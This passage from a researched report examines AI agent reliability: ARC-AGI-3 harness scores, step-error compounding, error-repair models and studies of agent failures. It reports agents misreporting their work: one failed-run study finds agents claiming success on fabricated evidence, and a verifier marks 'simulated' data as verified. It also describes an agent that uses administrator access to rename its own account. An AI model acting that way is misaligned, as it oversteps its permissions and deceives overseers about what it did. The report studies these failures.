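OpenAI first noticed the problem with GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, so the model lost its earlier observations as well as its reasoning. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text. OpenAI stood to gain from a higher score, but the foundation later found a similar effect in its own tests of Astra and now reports results from both harnesses.

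ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for six levels of reasoning effort. Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7% in the Standard harness, and at least 96.7% in the adapter at every level, even "none". At that level there should be little private reasoning to preserve, so a better record of the game may account for much of the gain. This is a guess, because neither OpenAI nor ARC Prize published separate scores for the two features.

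Which score to use depends on the question, but the popular comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% is wrong because the two scores come from different harnesses. TNW made this comparison in its launch coverage and later acknowledged the mistake in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. In the Standard harness, which both models used, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, still a very large gain in a short time.

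The adapter score seems a fairer comparison with people, because the human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier and did not have to rely on notes. The adapter also contains no hints about the games, unlike the specialised harnesses that researchers built during early testing. One of those harnesses raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another, which suggests that its designers' insight applied to some games and not others.

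However, the Standard score measures how well a model chooses what to write down, which matters outside games. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard conditions. Fable 5.2's score of 81.2% shows that models are getting closer without special memory features.

Astra's efficiency was more surprising than its ability to finish. With the adapter, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. The foundation had expected AI systems to need far more exploration than people, even when they succeeded.

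In another test, Astra could also write and run programs. On a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and moving patrols. It also wrote a tool that compared its predictions with what happened in the game. A single system learned the rules, planned with them and checked its understanding, and nobody had written software for that game.

### What each part adds

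It is unclear how much of this success comes from separate components for modelling and checking. Rodionov, a researcher at the AI company SingularityNET, had built an agent with many such components, and in the summer of 2026 he tested which ones it needed. He compared four versions of the agent, each with one more requirement than the last. All four ran on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and could write and run Python.

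The simplest version had to keep a written description of how the game worked. The next also had to maintain an executable world model, a program that simulates the game, so it could test plans without using real moves. The third received regular prompts to simplify that program by replacing special cases with general rules. This assumes that when several rules fit the same few observations, the simplest is the most likely to hold in the next level.

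The last version added replay verification. The agent's program has to reproduce the opening picture of each level, replay every recorded move and match the real game cell by cell. If the real square stopped at a wall and the simulated one went through it, the check reports a mismatch. A second check runs the agent's planner on completed levels to see whether its plans would have won. A program can pass and still have a wrong rule that no move has tested yet.

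Rodionov ran each version once on all 25 public games, using two OpenAI models at two levels of reasoning effort, "high" and the greater "xhigh". The first and last columns of figures show average scores on the benchmark's 0-to-100 scale, and the columns between them show how much each addition changed the score.

| Model and effort | Written description only | + executable model | + simplification | + verification | Full agent |
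|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | −0.62 | −2.94 | +8.56 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, xhigh | 40.67 | +4.05 | +8.38 | +0.62 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | −7.69 | +7.19 | +7.29 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, xhigh | 72.51 | −2.81 | +3.39 | +1.69 | 74.78 |

Requiring an executable model lowered the score in three of the four settings. Maintaining a simulator takes effort that the agent could put into playing, and an agent without one could still write a short script when it needed to. Verification helped in every setting, and simplification helped in all but the weakest, where the agent may not yet have had a sound model to simplify. On average, requiring the executable model lowered the score by 1.8 points, simplification raised it by 4.0 and verification raised it by 4.5.

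Some of these differences may be chance. On one game, the full agent scored 4.76 in one setting and between 48 and 100 in the other three. A swing of 95 points on one game moves the 25-game average by 3.8, more than several of the changes in the table. The last step also gave the agent ready-made templates and a fixed structure for its program, so checking alone doesn't explain the gain. By a measure based on the price of the text processed, the full agent used 1.8 to 3.3 times as many resources as the simplest agent.

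The choice of model and effort affected the score much more than the three additions did. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34 with GPT-5.4 at high effort to 73 with GPT-5.5 at xhigh. All three additions together added about seven points.

A follow-up with GPT-5.6 Sol supports the same conclusion. At the highest effort setting, the version with only a written description completed all 183 levels and scored 95.97, compared with 98.77 for the full agent. It cost less than a third as much as the full agent and used 41% fewer actions than the human baseline. At the next-highest setting, it failed five levels, while the full agent failed none. The full agent's additional components therefore still helped, but the model could finish the games without them at the highest setting.

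In OpenAI's test, the same model scored only 38.3% on the same games, even with its reasoning preserved. Rodionov's agents had files, Python and a much higher limit on actions per level. His study can't show how much each contributed, because every version had all three.

These scores may be seriously inflated, because the public games are easier than the private ones and OpenAI released both GPT-5.5 and Sol after the games were available online. Rodionov hid the benchmark's name from the agents and cut off their internet access, but a model could still recognise a game from its training data. He concludes only that Sol has mastered the public set. These problems affect the absolute scores more than the comparison between versions, since every version used the same model.

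The results support the sufficiency claim's premise that developers can add planning and checking, and they suggest that using a better model helps more than adding requirements. Strong models may already simulate and check without being told to when a game requires it. Rodionov mentions that they might create their own checks, but didn't test this.

However, the agents had only a limited ability to learn. Each game began with an empty workspace, so nothing an agent learned in one game could help it in the next. ARC-AGI-3 rewards fast learning over minutes or hours but does not test whether the agent would remember any of it a month later.

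### From games to general intelligence

The case for calling these results general intelligence has some merit. The games require a player to explore, build a model of an unfamiliar world, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. Astra did all of this on hidden games, in fewer moves than people, and it can also draft contracts and prove theorems. AlphaZero could only play board games. The foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and Astra met that standard on these games.

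Yet ARC Prize declines to call Astra an AGI, because the games have a narrow format, fixed rules and definite goals, while the real world is more complex and open-ended. It points out that it said when it launched the benchmark, before any system had scored well, that a high score would not show AGI.

Training could also have made the games less unfamiliar than they look. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier benchmarks. While solving one of their puzzles, Google's Gemini 3 correctly used the benchmark's number-to-colour mapping, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation warns that developers could train on huge numbers of similar games and raise the score without improving anything else. Keeping the test games private prevents a model from memorising them but doesn't prevent developers from training on similar ones. There is no public evidence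 that OpenAI did this, but outsiders have no good way to rule it out.

The foundation's competition shows that a specialised system can do well. In June, the leading entry was a small open model from the company Tufa Labs. ARC Prize describes the model as playing by writing and running Python. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs went on to win with 72.56%. That score isn't directly comparable with Astra's 62.7% because it comes from a different hidden set. But nobody thinks that an entry built for these games is an AGI, so a high score isn't enough to show that a system is one.

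Astra's breadth is better evidence of generality than its game score, but its performance is less even outside the games. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating ordinary computer software, for which people have written many manuals and tutorials. That score is lower than one would expect on such familiar software if success in unfamiliar games carried over directly to useful work.

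The games' similarities to chess may be part of the explanation. A player who finishes a level gets an immediate signal that is always correct. The same action in the same state always has the same effect, so one good experiment can settle a question, and a player who fails loses only some moves and can restart. An agent that sends a customer the wrong contract may not find out for a month, and it can't start over. The new systems need a tiny fraction of the practice AlphaZero needed, and nobody has to tell them the rules, but they have shown this mainly in settings where success can be checked exactly.

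The foundation is working on a successor, ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. According to Faisal, it will test whether a system can create new ideas as well as apply known ones. It will be harder to write an exact win condition for creating new ideas.

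## Execution of a known plan

When an agent fails at an unfamiliar game, it may have misread the rules, chosen a bad plan or made a mistake carrying out a good one, and the final score doesn't show which. To study execution separately, an experimenter has to give the agent the plan and the knowledge needed to follow it, and count the steps it completes before its first mistake.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) built such a test in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They began with the example of an agent choosing a flight. Its plan might be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and reviews, apply any discounts, and pick the best one. Each step involves looking something up and combining it with what the agent has found so far. The test reduces this to looking up numbers and adding them.

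### A dictionary and a running sum

The model gets a dictionary that assigns each of 100 common five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn, the experimenter names a word, and the model must look up its number, add it to a running total and report the new total. If "alarm" is 88, "coach" is −31 and "doubt" is −64, the right answers are 88, 57 and −7. The list of words is the plan and the dictionary is the knowledge, so the model doesn't have to devise a plan or recall any facts from training.

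The first tests used open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters from two families, Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The models had to give each total without writing out any reasoning first. All but the smallest in each family got the first step right almost every time, but few runs stayed free of mistakes for long. Even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

The models looked up numbers almost perfectly over long runs, and they were just as good at adding two numbers. They did somewhat worse when they had to add each number to their own running total, and much worse when they also had to look up each number before adding it. They struggled to keep track of a changing total while doing something else. An agent booking a trip has to keep track of its dates and budget in the same way.

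Larger models lasted many more turns. The task requires no knowledge beyond the dictionary, so the usual explanation for large models' advantage, that they know more, does not seem to apply. The researchers suggest that larger models may contain redundant circuits that average out errors. They tried to imitate this by taking a majority vote over several answers from a smaller model, which helped only a little.

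### The horizon formula

Fifteen turns seems very few for a model that almost never gets the first one wrong. To see what to expect, let p be the step accuracy, and assume that it is the same at every step, that errors are independent, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Two steps in a row then go right with probability p × p, and H steps with probability p^H. The horizon length at success rate s is the value of H for which

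p^H = s.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives H × ln(p) = ln(s), so

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5, this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps.

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 2 | less than 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Errors compound quickly over many steps. A model that is right 99% of the time would do very well in an exam, but it would complete a 500-step job without a mistake less than 1% of the time. A business that needs 99% of its jobs done correctly could only give this model jobs with a single step.

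An improvement from 99% to 99.9%, less than one percentage point, makes the horizon ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues emphasise this optimistic reading. The illusion in their title is the apparent slowdown in progress as scores on tests of short questions bunch up near 100%, even though the length of the tasks that models can complete may be growing as fast as ever.

Both readings are correct. When p is close to 1, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.693 / (1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. But going from 99% to 99.9% means removing nine of every ten remaining errors. The formula doesn't measure how hard that is, and the last errors may be the hardest to remove.

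The three assumptions are also unrealistic. Choosing a hotel is harder than typing a name, so step accuracy varies. One mistake can cause others, and an agent may notice and fix a mistake. Sinha and colleagues used the formula only as an illustration, then tested whether step accuracy stays constant.

### Self-conditioning

With a constant step accuracy of 99%, Qwen3-32B would have had an even chance of completing 69 turns without an error. To find out what went wrong, the researchers measured the accuracy of each update separately, accepting an addition if it was done correctly, even if it started from a wrong total. This accuracy fell as the runs got longer.

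The model might do worse in later turns because its context was longer or because the context contained its own mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with their own, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, any decline since turn 1 had to come from the length. Any further decline when more of the answers were wrong had to come from the errors, since the length stayed the same.

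Accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at turn 1 even with a perfect history, and it fell further with each increase in the share of wrong answers in the history. Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. The first effect largely disappeared in models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But their accuracy still fell as the history filled with errors.

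Training probably explains this. A language model learns to continue its context in the most likely way, and when the context is full of wrong totals, the most likely continuation is another wrong total.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 held steady even when every earlier answer was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may weaken the habit of continuing whatever is in the context, because it rewards success at the task. They also suggest that deleting the models' reasoning from earlier turns, as the test did, may have helped them approach each turn afresh.

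Other remedies were less successful. Telling Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not stop self-conditioning. When the researchers told models to recheck the total each turn, the Gemma models improved at first but soon ran out of context because the checks were so long. The Qwen3 reasoning models hardly improved, and sometimes made new arithmetic errors while checking. Showing the model only its most recent turns worked well, but this is possible because the latest total contains everything the model needs, whereas in a real project a decision from the first day may matter on the tenth.

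It is unclear how often self-conditioning affects agents in more realistic settings. The researchers read failed runs from three agent tests and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on the shopping test WebShop resembled it. They looked for agents that kept repeating an earlier mistake, which can have other causes. They also acknowledge that judging whether a step was correct in these tests is subjective, so the percentages are rough.

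### How far the models of 2025 could count

The researchers then gave models the whole list of words at once and asked only for the final sum. For each model, they searched for the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. None of the models tested without written reasoning, including DeepSeek-V3, could add up more than six words. DeepSeek-R1, which is built on V3, could add up more than 100.

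| Model (2025) | Steps at 80% success | Error rate per step, by the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The last column is only a rough conversion, since it relies on the formula's assumptions, but it illustrates the optimist's point. In a test of single additions, GPT-5 would score 99.99% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 99.81%. Hardly anyone would care about that difference, yet GPT-5 could get 18 times as far through a long list. The researchers ran each of these models only 20 to 50 times, so the small gap between Claude and Grok may be due to chance. Newer models have since replaced all four.

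A short program can add up 2,000 numbers without error, so an agent with access to Python should use one instead of adding them itself. But no program can determine whether a supplier's email answers the question, and the agent still has to call the right tool with the right inputs every time. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on their task is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work. The experiment shows that a model can have the plan and the knowledge and still fail, so execution is at least partly separate from planning.

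### LeCun's argument that language models are doomed

Yann LeCun used the same mathematics in March 2023 for a much stronger claim. Language models are autoregressive, which means that they write one token at a time, each based on the text so far. Let e be the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If the answer has n tokens, the probability that it is correct is

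(1 − e)^n.

When e, the chance of an error at each token, is 0.1%, a 1,000-token answer is correct 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never. In posts copied on the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, LeCun accepts that training can make e smaller but says it can't eliminate the problem. He proposes building models that don't generate text one token at a time. PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* reports that he repeated this position in September 2025.

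Hardly anyone disputes the algebra, but Miranda (2026) points out in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* that the argument depends on two empirical assumptions: that errors are independent, and that the model can't recover from them. If an error model that allows recovery fits the data better, the formula is still valid but doesn't describe real systems. Sawtell-Rickson (2025) reports in *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* that LeCun himself called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, who asked whether a model might correct itself as it went along.

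The running-sum experiment bears on both assumptions. In models that answer immediately, errors aren't independent. Self-conditioning means each mistake raises the chance of another, so these models do worse than LeCun's formula predicts. But the results for reasoning models are strong evidence against his argument. Reasoning makes a model write far more tokens before it answers. If each token carried the same risk of ruining the answer, reasoning would make models less accurate, yet it increased the number of steps DeepSeek's model could complete from a handful to over 100.

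LeCun's argument mistakenly treats every wrong token as final. A model that writes "88 − 31 = 59" in its reasoning can correct this to 57 on the next line and still give the right answer. The argument is more persuasive for actions, since an agent can't take back an email or a payment by writing another sentence. But that problem comes from acting in the world, and a system that didn't write one token at a time would face it too.

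### Ord's half-life

Every step in the running-sum task is the same size. Real tasks don't divide into equal steps, so Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) measures a task's length by the time a person would need to do it. The data came from METR, an organisation that had tested agents on 170 tasks, mostly in software, and recorded how long each took people.

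Ord proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. Its success rate then declines like the radioactivity of a sample, and the agent has a half-life: the task length, T₅₀, at which it succeeds half the time. For a task of length t,

success rate = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀).

Doubling a task's length squares the success rate, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one task has a 25% chance of completing another twice as long. This is the horizon formula with minutes in place of steps. The longest task an agent can complete with 80% success is about a third of its half-life. For 99% success it is about a seventieth, and for 99.9% about a seven-hundredth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model, had a half-life of 59 minutes. The formula predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and METR measured 15.

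Ord took the good fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, all of which must succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from mistakes. People seemed to do better, succeeding about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and still more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would give less than 1%. People may be better at correcting themselves, or the data may mix skilled and less skilled people.

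He withdrew the proposal in February 2026. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve with a second parameter, k:

success rate = exp(−(t / λ)^k).

Here λ sets the scale, and k determines how the risk of failure changes during a task. If k is 1, the risk is constant, and if k is lower, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found values of k around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of one hour. With k = 0.6, it would succeed on 35% of two-hour tasks, compared with 25% under a constant risk. But its 99% horizon would be about three seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant risk.

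A third curve, the one METR uses, fits slightly better than Hamilton's and gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long as his. All three curves roughly agree in the middle, where most of the data are, but differ at the high success rates that matter to a business. Ord concludes that 99% horizons are very uncertain.

Any such curve can also mislead readers about how an agent's risk of failure changes during a task. Suppose half of all one-hour tasks are easy, with a 90% success rate, and half are hard, with a 10% success rate, so the agent succeeds at 50% overall. If the risk stays constant within each kind, two-hour tasks have success rates of 81% and 1%, which average 41%. A single constant risk would predict 25%. The average is higher because the runs that survive the first hour are mostly on easy tasks, but it could be mistaken for evidence that the agent got more careful in the second hour.

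Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that no curve of the kinds METR and Hamilton fitted can rule out a risk that rises during a task, however good the data. To detect such a rise, Zhao proposes running the same task more than once. In the example, the agent succeeds twice in a row on a one-hour task 41% of the time (the average of 81% for easy tasks and 1% for hard ones), as often as it succeeds once on a two-hour task. This match indicates that the risk is constant during a task. If the second hour were riskier than the first, the agent would succeed twice on the one-hour task more often than once on the two-hour task.

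When Zhao applied this test to METR's repeated runs, no model showed clear evidence of a falling risk. In an older release of the data, all five leading models showed signs of a rising risk, but in a newer release the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. The test also assumes that the mix of easy and hard tasks is the same at every length, which can't be confirmed from the data. Longer tasks may also be harder for agents than the human times suggest. Zhao says settling this requires experiments on the same task at several lengths. Sinha and colleagues ran that kind of experiment and found that the risk rose, at least for models that didn't reason first.

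### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The difference between planning and execution was also central to a public argument in June 2025. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that they could make longer or shorter. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, which has three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks, this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

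Each model did well on small puzzles, but its accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks and began to fail at around eight. As the models approached the size at which they failed, they also began to write less reasoning, although they were far from their output limit. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that reasoning models had not learned to solve problems in a general way. In *A knockout blow for LLMs*, published by Communications of the ACM, Gary Marcus welcomed the result as confirming a weakness he had written about for years.

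In the most informative test, the researchers gave the models the solution method, so the models only had to carry it out. Their accuracy still collapsed at about the same problem size as when they had to find the method themselves. Shojaee and colleagues thought this made the failure worse, since following a method should be much easier than finding one. Sinha and colleagues concluded instead that the models had failed at execution. They argued that the models must already have known what to do, because they made many correct moves before their first mistake, so supplying the plan couldn't help.

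*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, objects to the tests. Some of the puzzles had no solution, and writing out every move may exceed a model's output limit. The reply recommends accepting other forms of answer, such as a short program that solves Tower of Hanoi for any number of disks, to separate understanding a method from executing it.

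The output limit matters only for the largest puzzles. At roughly ten tokens per move, the list of moves for 13 disks would not fit in the 64,000 tokens allowed, but the list for eight disks takes only about 2,600. Claude's first mistake with ten disks came at around move 100, long before it could have reached the limit.

The execution interpretation fits the Tower of Hanoi better, though a constant error rate can't explain the collapse. A model that completes 31 moves 95% of the time should complete 255 moves about 66% of the time, but these models' success rate was close to zero. Their error rate must have risen on longer puzzles, because of self-conditioning or because they cut their reasoning short. The failures were also erratic. Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with twelve.

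In another puzzle, pairs of people have to cross a river in a small boat while obeying rules about who may be left with whom. Claude typically went wrong after about four moves and failed a version that takes only 11 moves to solve. Errors had little time to accumulate in four moves, so this looks more like a failure to find the plan than to carry it out. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few examples of the puzzle in training. Both sides were therefore partly right, but about different puzzles.

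### A million moves without a mistake

Five months later, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that their system had solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model without reasoning training. At an error rate of one in a thousand, the model would normally make about a thousand mistakes over that many moves.

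The system, called MAKER, divides the work as finely as possible. Each call gives the model the solution method, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model returns one move and the resulting position, which go into the next call. No call includes the rest of the history, so earlier mistakes can't influence the model as they do in a long conversation.

MAKER then takes a vote on every move. It asks the model for the same step repeatedly until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer comes up with probability p and there is only one wrong alternative, the right answer wins with probability

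p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k).

With p = 0.999 and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, so the chance of completing all the moves correctly is about 99.9%. With p = 0.99, a three-vote lead gives a 34% chance of a perfect run, but a four-vote lead raises it to about 99%. The lead needed grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so even a very long task needs few extra votes per step.

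Voting only works if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake, which is the problem of shared blind spots again. Meyerson and colleagues checked for this by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen steps, and no step went wrong both times. They also discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Long answers suggested that the model was confused, and about 10% of them were wrong. Discarding these answers made it less common for two votes on the same step to both be wrong. Even so, one difficult step took 18 rounds of voting.

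Voting helped little in the running-sum experiment, probably because all the votes were based on the same flawed history. In MAKER, each vote starts from a short, clean description of the position.

The experiment depended on a lot of preparation. The researchers supplied the solution method, although they note that it is the one models suggest most often. They also decided in advance how to divide the task into steps, and say that doing this well automatically is an open problem. They knew the right answer at every step, so they could measure the error rate beforehand. A short description of the disks contained everything the next call needed. Above all, the right answer had to be the most likely one, because otherwise voting makes the wrong answer more certain to win.

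A few lines of code can solve the Tower of Hanoi, so the achievement has no practical value in itself, as Meyerson and colleagues more or less concede. But it shows that a weak model with the right harness can be almost perfectly reliable when executing a million steps, so long as people have already planned and divided up the work.

Even with this preparation, a call can fail in two ways. *LEAD* (2026), which studies the same puzzle, distinguishes choosing the wrong move from choosing the right move but describing its result incorrectly. If a wrong description wins the vote, the next call receives no history that would reveal the mistake, so isolating each step also makes errors harder to repair.

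Parts of office work could use the same method. Before paying for a flight, a harness could use several separate model calls to read the travel date from the itinerary, and click only when enough of the answers agree. Voting on a letter to a client is much harder, because no two drafts will be identical. Meyerson and colleagues suggest that another model could judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but that model would also make mistakes.

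## Catching and undoing errors during a long run

The horizon formula assumes that an agent never repairs a mistake. People make mistakes all day and still finish their work, because they retype the wrong digit or ring back to correct a date. Suppose an agent carries out each step correctly with probability p, and catches and repairs a share c of its errors. Only the unrepaired errors then count, so its effective step accuracy is

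1 − (1 − p)(1 − c).

With p = 0.99 and c = 0.9, the agent gets one step in a hundred wrong but repairs nine of every ten errors. Its effective accuracy is 1 − 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.999, and its 50% horizon grows from 69 steps to 693. In general, repair makes the horizon about 1 / (1 − c) times as long. This is the best argument for expecting self-verification to solve the execution problem, because repair lengthens the horizon tenfold without making the agent more accurate at single steps.

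However, a high c is hard to achieve, because the agent has to notice the error in time, trace it to its source, and be able to reverse it. If it notices 90% of its errors in time, traces 90% of those, and can reverse 90% of the ones it traces, c is only 0.73, and the horizon grows less than fourfold.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives a small model of whether an agent repairs its errors in time. At each step after an error, the agent has a chance r of repairing it, and the error has a chance b of becoming irreversible. The agent eventually repairs a share r / (r + b) of its errors, which is five in six if r = 0.25 and b = 0.05. If such an agent makes errors on 3% of its steps, it has about a 60% chance of being in an error-free state after 100 steps, compared with 5% if it never repairs anything. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show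 why quick detection matters. Quick detection helps much less with an error that takes effect at once, such as a payment to the wrong account, because b is then close to 1.

### What agents notice

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) separately measured whether agents notice errors by breaking their tools during simulated jobs such as booking travel and managing files. Some faults produced an error message, while others returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number off by 20% to 60%. The agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of those with a wrong value.

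Even the 58.8% figure overstates how well the agents detected faults, because they also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where Kraishan had injected none. Some of those reports, however, concerned ordinary errors in the simulation. Telling the agents to check every result didn't help. Models with reasoning training noticed slightly fewer faults than their counterparts without it, though they changed their plans more often. The six models included Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1, so the exact rates may not apply to today's best models.

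Agents also have trouble seeing their own mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science, with the first mistake in each marked by people. After a first mistake, agents still solved the task in 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never noticed the mistake. When nothing was visibly broken, they caught it themselves in only about one run in seven. If agents repaired 30.5% of their errors (c = 0.305), the horizon would be less than one and a half times as long as with no repair. This is a rough conversion, because the 30.5% counts runs, not individual errors.

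An uncorrected error also makes later errors more likely. In the software runs, agents got 3.0% of steps wrong after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. Some of this difference probably arises because errors cluster on hard tasks anyway, but the repair formula doesn't account for the difference at all.

Feedback from the environment often seems to help agents recover from mistakes they don't notice on their own. The software agents failed to catch the mistake through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time because a failing test or an error message alerted them. Agents doing computer-use tasks in a terminal usually noticed their mistakes but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues call these recovery results directional because the samples were smaller, and the two sets of tasks also differed in more than their feedback. Still, it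 makes sense that noticing a mistake helps less when nothing confirms that a fix has worked.

### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues describe an agent working in a simulated software company. It had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent was using an administrator's account in the company chat. It opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner" instead of looking Alex up. It then sent its question, addressed to Alex, to someone else. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply. When the run ended, it had copied nothing and the account still had the wrong name.

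Waiting is reasonable after asking a question, so none of those 81 turns looks like an error by itself. The agent had also twice observed the evidence of what it had done. To find out how common such patterns are, Wang and colleagues examined 95 other failed runs by six multi-agent systems, mostly on research questions. They used Anthropic's Claude to read each run's full record and identify the earliest fault that led to the failure.

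| What the record contained | Runs (of 95) |
|---|---|
| Evidence against the error before the failure | 68 |
| An agent that acted on this evidence | 7 |
| Any agent or tool that flagged a problem | 29 |
| A response that fully removed the error | 0 |
| A fault that restoring the agent's earlier state would have fixed | 35 |

The typical fault entered 18% of the way through the run, and the failure became visible after another 67% of the run. In 41 runs, contrary evidence was in an agent's context but no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported those gyms as verified. When agents did respond to a problem, they usually changed the next action but kept the mistaken belief behind it, so the problem came back in another form.

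Restoring an agent's state means going back to a saved copy of its context and plan. In 56 runs this would not have been enough, because the fault lay in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, and the restored agent would probably have repeated it. This is a judgement, since nobody reran the agents, and some might have done better on a second attempt because a language model doesn't always make the same choice twice.

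The zero in the table is weaker evidence against agents than it appears, because Wang and colleagues studied only failed runs, and a run in which the agent fully repaired its fault would probably have succeeded. Their figures therefore can't be used to estimate c. They also didn't have people check Claude's annotations, although in 59% of the runs that already had human labels, Claude placed the fault within one step of the mistake that people had marked as decisive. The runs come from collections published in 2025, and current agents may behave differently.

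Some of these failures weren't entirely the agents' fault. In the larger collection, 26 of one system's 58 runs ended when a content filter blocked the coordinating model. In 25 of those runs, the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written.

### What successful runs did differently

*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares 610 successful and 1,184 failed runs by coding agents that work through a command line. Claude drafted the labels, and people reviewed the runs and chose the final labels.

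Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the successful runs. Error signals appeared about equally often in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to a signal while they could still recover in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones. This agrees with the finding that agents often ignore contrary evidence. It doesn't prove that ignoring the signals caused the failures, because many signals came too late. In a typical failed run of 27 steps, the agent made the decisive error at step 7 and was past recovery by about step 12, but the first visible sign came at about step 16. "Past recovery" means only that the agent never got back on track.

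In one run, the agent tried to enter a repository's folder at step 2, but the command failed without an error message. The agent could have checked its current folder with one command at step 3, but it assumed it was in the right place and built an entire website in the wrong folder. It found out at step 23, when it tried to save its work and the version-control software reported no repository there.

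A second model monitoring the run might catch such errors sooner. To test this, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a task's requirements and the beginning of a run, and asked whether the run was already unrecoverable. It identified 28.8% of the runs that were already unrecoverable, and rarely gave a warning before a run reached that point. Without the requirements, it identified only 18.2%, which suggests that a monitor needs a precise description of what the agent is supposed to achieve.

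In 26% of the failed runs, the agent claimed success based on fabricated evidence. Gorman (2026), in *The Secret To Long-Horizon Agent Autonomy?*, calls this "silent failing" and thinks it explains many stories of agents that work alone for days. Gorman, a consultant who sells training to programmers, sees good reasons to believe that nobody will ever achieve reliable long runs with this technology. He is right that an agent's report of success is poor evidence, but "ever" is too strong. The agents in this study used 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, and even they often repaired their errors.

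### Finding where an error began

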